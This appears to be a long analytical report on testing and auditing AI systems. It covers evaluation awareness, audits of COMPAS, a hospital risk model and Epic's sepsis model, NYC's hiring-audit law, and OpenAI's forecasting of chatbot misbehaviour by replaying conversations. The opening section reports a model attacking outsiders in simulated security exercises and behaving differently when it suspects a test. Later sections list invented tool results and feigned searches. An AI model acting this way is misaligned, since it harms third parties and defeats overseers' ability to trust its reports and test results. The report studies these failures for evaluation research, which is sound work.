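This is a serious problem for tests that question a model about its values or its situation, because Mythos 5 gave the right answer and then did the wrong thing. Five of the other six models in the comparison frequently did the same. The replay was itself a simulation, and a model that recognized this would have had less reason to hold back, so the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part. They think the problem was minor for Mythos 5, which said in fewer than 10% of runs in a related set of exercises that its tools were returning invented results.

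Evaluation awareness does not seem to explain why Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning. The company had never run the kind of security exercise in which the model went wrong, one that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. An audit can miss a problem this way even when the model does not detect that it is being tested.

### Did the newer models improve?

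The related exercises covered 100 simulated scenarios and eight models. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on outsiders in 60% of runs. Among later Claude models, the figure was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. The later models also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment evaluation, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

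Anthropic puts more weight on training as an explanation for the improvement. It found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, so those exercises may account for some of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between the company and the institute. Both explanations could be partly right, and neither organisation has published an experiment that would show how much each contributes.

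In earlier AISI tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they detected that they were being evaluated.

### How far to trust a good result

On one reading of this evidence, awareness has made good test results untrustworthy. On another, its measured effect is usually small, so the results are roughly right. The difference matters a great deal for a model like Mythos 5.2. If a model suspects a test in a share $a$ of test runs, and fails at a rate $p_1$ when it suspects one and $p_0$ when it does not, the tester will measure

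$$a\,p_1 + (1-a)\,p_0.$$

Suppose that $a$ is 0.96 in tests and zero in real use, and take the cheating rates from peralice's experiment. For a model that responds like Fable 5.2, the tester would measure about 8%, and the rate in use would be 34%. For one that responds like Fable 5.1, the tester would measure 53%, and the rate in use would be 57%. Awareness is equally common in both cases, but only the first result is badly misleading. (A passing suspicion may well affect a model less than a plain statement in the prompt, so the real distortion could be smaller.)

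Counting only the runs whose output does not mention a test is a poor solution. It would leave about 40 of 1,000 runs. If none of those 40 contained a failure, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 7%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 runs were counted and none contained a failure. The model may also have detected signs of a test in some of the 40 runs without this appearing in its output.

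There is decent but limited evidence that models behave only slightly differently when tested. The average shifts in the Transluce study were around one percentage point, Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to being told about a test, and OpenAI's agents did not react significantly either. But the average effect could be small even if the effect is large for the few kinds of behaviour that testers care about most, and the Fable 5.2 results suggest that a new model can respond quite differently from the one before it. It seems reasonable to treat the effect as unknown for each new model until somebody has measured it. A bad result is worth taking seriously even if the model said it was in a simulation, because models in the 2026 incidents said the same when they were on the real internet.

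To separate the two explanations, researchers could run Opus 5.5, one of the later Claude models, on the same 100 scenarios while suppressing its internal signs of awareness that it is being tested. If it still almost never attacked, better training would be the more likely explanation. If the attack rate rose towards 60%, awareness would be more likely. Researchers would need to confirm that the suppression had worked, for instance by checking that the model was worse at identifying the purpose of the exercise, and compare its effect with that of a random disturbance of the same size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 5%, they would need about 280 runs with suppression and 280 without.

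Developers could also compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, a check that doesn't depend on finding the right direction inside the model. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and production, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes building tests from real past conversations, partly so that models have less reason to suspect a test. If a model's failure rates in tests matched those in comparable real situations, it would matter much less how often it had thought about being tested. Comparing the rates of severe failures that are rare in both settings would take an enormous number of conversations, so developers would probably still have to rely on experiments that suppress models' awareness of being tested.

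## Observation: what audits of systems in use have found and missed

Once people have used a system for a while, an auditor can compare its predictions with what later happened. Three well-known audits did this for models that scored criminal defendants in Florida, patients in a hospital's care programme, and patients at risk of sepsis in Michigan. None of the auditors needed an explanation of an individual score.

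### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

COMPAS is a commercial tool that uses a questionnaire to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, on a scale from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), reporters used the state's open-records law to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They matched these to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and checked who had been booked into jail for a new offence within two years. They counted scores of 5 or more as "higher risk".

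| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the score's developer, both did the arithmetic correctly but relied on different rows. ProPublica concluded from the third and fourth rows that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied, based on the last row, that the label meant about the same for both groups.

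An invented example shows why the two kinds of fairness conflict. Suppose a score rates people as high or low risk and is *calibrated*, meaning that each rating carries the same risk in both groups. In each group, 60% of people rated high reoffend, as do 20% of those rated low. Each group has 1,000 members, but 50% of group A reoffend, compared with 30% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
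| Rated high | 750 | 250 |
| Reoffend, among those rated high | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Rated low | 250 | 750 |
| Reoffend, among those rated low | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Rated high, among those who do not reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Rated low, among those who reoffend | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

People who do not reoffend are about four times as likely to be rated high in group A as in group B. The developer can't avoid this by choosing the ratings differently. If 60% of people rated high and 20% of people rated low reoffend in both groups, group A can have 500 reoffenders among its 1,000 people only if 750 are rated high, and group B can have 300 among its 1,000 only if 250 are.

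Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a general equation for this:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Here $p$ is the share of the group that reoffends (the base rate), and PPV is the share of people rated high who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders rated high, and FNR is the share of reoffenders rated low. If PPV is equal in both groups but $p$ is not, at least one of the error rates must differ, unless the score never wrongly rates anyone high. Chouldechova also found a large gap in error rates at a stricter cut-off for "higher risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

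Equal error rates would have made the "higher risk" label mean different things for the two groups. If the score had had its overall false positive rate (32%) and false negative rate (37%) in both groups, black defendants labeled "higher risk" would have had a 67% chance of reoffending, compared with 56% for white defendants with the same label. A judge who read the label the same way for everyone would then have been too harsh on white defendants.

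Which kind of fairness matters more depends on what the label leads to. If it added 30 days in custody, then among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants would have been held about six days longer on average than white defendants. If it led to extra help, the same gap might count as an advantage. An audit can measure these effects, but choosing which kind of fairness to prioritize is a moral decision.

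The audit also had weaknesses in its data. It measured reoffending by new jail bookings, so heavier policing of one group could raise that group's base rate even if its behaviour was no different. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of records if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. Correcting this mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to about 36% but hardly changes the error rates, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not. Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data, which auditors working under a nondisclosure agreement usually cannot do.

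### When cost stood in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. The places are expensive, so commercial models rank patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one such model at a large academic hospital, using the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients scoring in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

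At the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same score. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

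The cause was that the developer had trained the model to predict how much a patient would cost in the following year, as a measure of need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care.

The researchers could find this because they had both insurance claims and electronic health records for the same patients. The claims gave each patient's costs, and the health records gave diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure. An auditor with only the claims would probably have passed the model, because it predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

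An explanation of the scores could easily have failed to reveal the fault too. Race was not an input, so even a perfectly faithful feature attribution would have assigned it no importance. It might have correctly shown a patient that a low score came from few hospital visits and low spending. The useful information about the model's design was the quantity it predicted, which a developer could disclose in one sentence without revealing any weights.

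According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the developer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a replacement for cost. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?* reports that adding a prediction of chronic conditions reduced the bias by 84%. This is an unusually good result for an outside audit, and it depended on the developer being willing to retrain the model.

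### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

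The Michigan researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it (0.5 for guessing). They measured 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model gave an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Even correct alerts were often of little use, because doctors had already begun treatment. The model caught 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

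Most of the difference from Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

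Other hospitals found similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the sepsis model and got an average AUC of 0.65. Two other Epic models, for readmission and end-of-life care, also did worse than the company had reported. Epic's model for predicting when patients will deteriorate, however, scored 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported.

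### What exposed the faults

In all three cases, auditors found the problem by comparing scores with outcomes. The sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, which a person can read, but hospitals could not see inside it because it was proprietary. Someone who read the weights might have become suspicious on noticing that antibiotic orders raised the score, but would still have needed patient outcomes to find that the model missed two-thirds of cases.

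Choosing the right outcome to measure mattered as much as having outcome data. The health model looked fair when judged by cost but unfair when judged by illness, and the sepsis model looked good when judged by billing codes. An auditor who accepts the developer's choice of outcome may therefore miss a mistake in that choice.

All of this evidence came after the systems were in use. In Broward County, 1,154 black and white defendants who did not reoffend had already received a higher-risk label. Sicker patients had already lost places in the care programme to healthier ones. The sepsis model had been on sale for about three years before the Michigan results appeared. We can't infer how many patients it harmed, because doctors recognised many of the cases it missed.

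### Audits required by law

Each of these audits depended on researchers or reporters who happened to take an interest. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the world's first law requiring companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use it.

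The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}.$$

If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Stoyanovich and Wood include this rule in their course readings in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 must publish it but can keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

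The ratio doesn't measure outcomes. A tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1, and so would one that was good at finding able men but very bad at finding able women, provided it selected equal shares of each. The three audits above could distinguish such cases because they used records of what happened later. The ratio also leaves out age and disability. It is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, and it can expose a tool that rejects one group far more often than another, but it can't establish much else. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) note that even some of the auditors who carry out these audits say they are not full evaluations of a hiring tool.

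Few employers seem to publish audit reports. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a report.

An outsider can't tell how many of the employers without a published audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, and the employer judges whether it does. An employer that published no audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. This ambiguity is the "null compliance" of the paper's title. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. That could mean that most tools treat groups similarly, or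 that employers with bad results found a reason not to publish them.

The city agency responsible for enforcement did not resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's compliance checks. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one problem, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. They also made 12 test calls to the city about hiring tools, and operators directed only three to the right place.

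The agency has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would probably produce more published ratios, but it would not make the ratio a better measure. It also might not help much with tools that employers have decided the law does not cover.

### The right to an explanation

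European law also gives individuals rights. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy. She asked the agency how it had reached this result.

The Court held that data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The agency could not satisfy this by sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because she could not have understood either. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If an agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court,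 which then decides how much the person may see.

This standard is sensible. The phrase "actually applied" seems to require faithfulness. Even a lender using a neural network can learn what would have changed a result by rerunning the model, so a model's complexity doesn't justify withholding an explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. That person can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include many of those used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. The explanation is broader than a description of the model because it also covers what the human decision-maker did with the score.

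Under the Act as adopted in 2024, article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and hiring. The proposal did not change the date of article 86, but the right covers only high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it while the definition is postponed.

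Such rights help a person correct a mistake in their file or decide what to change before applying again. They would not have exposed the faults that the three audits found. A patient who gets an accurate explanation of their own score can't tell from it that people of another race with the same score are healthier. Experiments have also shown that a company that wants to mislead people can build a biased model whose explanations make it look unbiased.

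### What the records leave out

Records of past decisions often lack the outcomes that matter most. Suppose our lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 570 of those 600 repay. The auditor can calculate how often the lender was wrong to approve someone, but not how often it was wrong to refuse. If the model is unfair to one group, the people harmed are mostly among the 400 who were refused. The lender could estimate how many of them would repay by approving 100 at random. If 80 repaid, the repayment rate among all refused applicants would probably be between 71% and 87%, but the lender would have made 20 bad loans to learn this.

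The medical audits largely avoided this problem because the hospitals kept records on patients whether or not the model had selected them. COMPAS is harder to audit because its scores can affect the outcome that auditors use to test them. If a judge detains someone because of a high score, that person has less opportunity to reoffend.

A system may also change after an audit. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, far better than the original's 0.63 at Michigan. A hospital that rejected the new version because of the 2021 audit would have relied on out-of-date evidence. But that audit remained relevant to the more than 100 organisations still using the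 original in August 2025.

Results also vary between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. This seems right, although small hospitals may not have the staff.

The audited party can also influence an audit's scope. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that an auditor whose client is the company will tend to choose measures the client can pass. This was possible with COMPAS, where an auditor could have reported either the error rates or the meaning of the label and truthfully reached opposite conclusions. Local Law 144 prescribes the measure but lets the employer decide whether its tool needs an audit. Choices made for technical reasons can also narrow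 the scope. In the test of the second sepsis model, the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

A company may treat an auditor differently from a customer. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A lender that recognised an auditor's invented applicants could similarly send them to a fairer model. Records of past decisions are safer evidence, because the company made those decisions before it knew anyone would check. They are safer still if somebody else holds them. ProPublica got Northpointe's scores from the sheriff's office, so Northpointe could not choose which ones to hand over. An auditor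 who has to ask the company for its logs can at least compare a sample with the letters customers received.

### Harms that only use reveals

Vadlamani and colleagues argue that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment, when the population changes, users adapt to the system or people find unplanned uses for it. Testing before release can miss these behaviours, although it may seem preferable because audits of this kind have the weaknesses above and come after people have been affected.

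The problems found in the three audits could have been found before the scores affected anyone, given outcome data and a reason to look. The developer of the health model could have compared its predictions with medical records before selling it, since the gap between cost and illness already existed. A hospital could have run the sepsis model for a few months without showing doctors the scores, then counted the cases it missed. The four health systems in the 2026 study did something similar when they kept the old version running in the background after switching to the new one. Northpointe could have calculated error rates by race from data on past defendants.

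The reply is much stronger for harms that depend on how people respond. Doctors could have corrected the health model's bias, because they saw each patient's records and made many of the enrolment decisions. If they had chosen the sickest patients at each level of the score, about 27% of those enrolled would have been Black. The actual figure was 19.2%, hardly more than the 18.3% expected if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. A silent trial could not have measured this, because the doctors would not have seen the scores.

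## Comparisons: tests before release against behaviour after it

A developer can check how well a test predicts behaviour in use by writing down predictions before release and later comparing them with what happened. OpenAI has done something close to this for several language models. Researchers and reporters have made rougher comparisons for medical devices and for a model that screened welfare applications in Amsterdam.

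### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested a method that reuses real ChatGPT conversations. When OpenAI is about to replace an old model with a new one, the researchers

1. draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, with identifying details removed, and cut each off after one of the user's messages,
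2. have the new model write the next reply,
3. search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before,
4. add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a way of grading each, and count how often each occurs, which gives the forecast,
5. grade the new model's real conversations in the same way after release, and compare.

The grader is another language model with written instructions for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, sexual content, inventing web search results, and falsely telling users that work is going on in the background.

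The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best evidence because the researchers fixed them before looking at the real rates, whereas they made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

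### Will a behaviour become more common?

A forecast can be useful even if it gives only the direction of a change. For nine kinds of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing set of hard prompts, which are real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Over three releases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including those for which OpenAI has no hard prompts, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes this large.

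Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the simulation was right where the hard prompts were wrong in only five of them. Three of those five concerned extremist content. The hard prompts had produced no extremist replies from any of the models, so they could not indicate a change in either direction. If we include smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. The simulation still looks better, but by less than 92% against 54% suggests.

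The simulation can also help show whether a change in behaviour comes from the model. To predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common, the researchers compared simulated rates for the new and old models. If both models answer the same sort of conversations under the same conditions, any difference larger than chance must come from the models. A change in the real rates is harder to interpret, because users may have changed too, and OpenAI adjusts its models' instructions while the models are in use. For a typical behaviour, the real rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next.

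### How common will it be?

Predicting the rate itself is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
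| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first two forecasts were excellent. Nobody looking only at GPT-5.2 would have known that its successor would misstate tool results three times as often. The last two forecasts were worse than having none.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and real rates across 60 forecasts for three releases, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some of the behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that gets this roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the model would behave like GPT-5.2. The median error is a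 factor of about 1.5 for both.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this no-change guess. They scored each forecast by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

where $p$ is the predicted rate and $K$ is the number of replies with the behaviour among the $N$ they graded. A lower score is better, and a forecast does particularly badly if it is far too low for a common behaviour. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). Fabricated facts alone made the difference, and without them the simulation would have come out ahead. But its average also depended heavily on its success with tool results.

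The researchers point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most. It had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Before release, however, a developer knows only which rates the simulation predicts will change, not which ones will. By the published figures, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours, and it was closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than the no-change guess for four of them. A developer who saw one of these predicted changes would therefore have had little reason to prefer the forecast to GPT-5.2's rate.

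The comparison with the hard prompts went better, though it is less conclusive than the researchers had planned. The forecasts they registered on 6 March 2026, before release, did not clearly beat the hard prompts (p = 0.13). They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts clearly beat the hard prompts (p = 0.006), but the researchers later found a mistake that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were, and correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047. They say the corrected result should not count as confirmation, because they had seen the outcomes by then.

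### Where the errors came from

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. The forecast implied that the problem would almost disappear relative to GPT-5.2, but the rate tripled.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4 itself. This splits the error into two parts:

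$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{\text{real rate}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{old}}$, the forecast, is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on the old conversations, and $r_{\text{new}}$ is its simulated rate on the new ones. The first fraction reflects changes in what people ask. The second reflects differences between the simulation and the real product, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same. For the worst forecasts, most of the error was in the second fraction. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

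This is good news for the method, because OpenAI can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulation generated replies through a different system from the one that serves the public, and they say they have since corrected this. But the test covered fairly similar models. A model with a major new ability might attract requests that hardly appear in last month's conversations, and the first fraction could then be much larger.

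### What the simulation can miss

Researchers can also use the method to look for problems that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before that release. The result is encouraging, but it covers one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the search. In GPT-5.4's real conversations they found no new kind of misbehaviour. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming their search catches everything that turns up at least ten times.

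Rare failures are a bigger problem, because a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000, and that it still needs tests designed to provoke rare and severe failures. For example, a random sample of ordinary chats is a poor way to find cases where a model helps someone with a weapon.

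A forecast can also match the rate measured after release and still mislead, because the same grader produces both numbers. If the grader misses a certain kind of deception before release, it will probably miss it afterwards, and both numbers would then be too low. For several behaviours, the grader infers the model's intent from its chain of thought, so the grader would become less reliable if models stopped revealing their intent there.

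### Can the model tell?

Williams and colleagues also measured how test-like the simulation seemed. They showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, whether they were exam questions, coding tasks or alignment evaluations. It also classified 5.38% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The traditional tests often had obvious features that made them recognisable, such as a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

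The model's unprompted reasoning showed a similar pattern. In 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, depending on the type, the model stated that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 62% to 76% of alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all of these measures, the rates in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

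The simulation probably predicted better than the hard prompts in the earlier comparison because it used a random sample of conversations instead of a selection of past failures. The evidence does not show that it predicted better because the model failed to recognise it, since the hard prompts also came from real users, and OpenAI says that tests built from real traffic avoid being recognised as tests. The simulation's low rate of recognition is still valuable for models that behave better when they suspect a test.

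### Agents that use tools

A tester can regenerate a chatbot's reply from the conversation alone, but an agent that edits files and sends network requests also depends on things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They tried this with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff.

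To check how realistic the result was, they gave a third model one real and one simulated run and asked it to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the model simulating the tools a copy of the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

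OpenAI still uses this approach. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and got about half as many serious warnings as with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. But a simulation can look like a real run and still predict the wrong rate of misbehaviour, and there is less evidence on rates for agents than for chat. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. That tests whether the simulation is realistic, but not whether old tasks predict how people will use a new agent.

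### A version for outside auditors

Outside auditors can't normally get recent ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using 100,000 of these conversations. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

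*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) studied the same approach across five OpenAI models. WildChat rates and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Calculator hacking showed up in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the original conversations could not have contained anything like it. Grading without the chain of thought, as an outsider would usually have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0.

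Errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks as for other misbehaviour. This is to be expected, because two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models unusually well because it came from ChatGPT users. An auditor could reasonably use it to look for common faults in a chatbot or to compare models roughly, but not to declare an agent safe.

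### Recalls of medical devices

Medical devices have a longer record after release. American regulators clear nearly all AI devices through a route called 510(k). *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that this route requires a new product to be "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. It does not require a trial on patients. Some manufacturers validate their devices clinically anyway, so researchers can ask whether those devices do better.

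Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared devices to the regulator's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Of these recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

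A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices and found a weaker link. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of software-only devices. After adjusting for this difference and many other factors, the researchers estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. The uncertainty in each estimate was far larger than the difference between them.

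The true effect could be larger or smaller than this estimate. Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems reported after release. If a device is released with a fault that a study would have caught, and the fault leads first to complaints and then to a recall, adjusting for the complaints hides part of the effect. But neither study can rule out that careful companies both run more trials and build better devices, in which case requiring trials from everyone might achieve less than the raw figures suggest. Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may press for early launches. Alternatively, these companies may sell more units, so faults are noticed more often.

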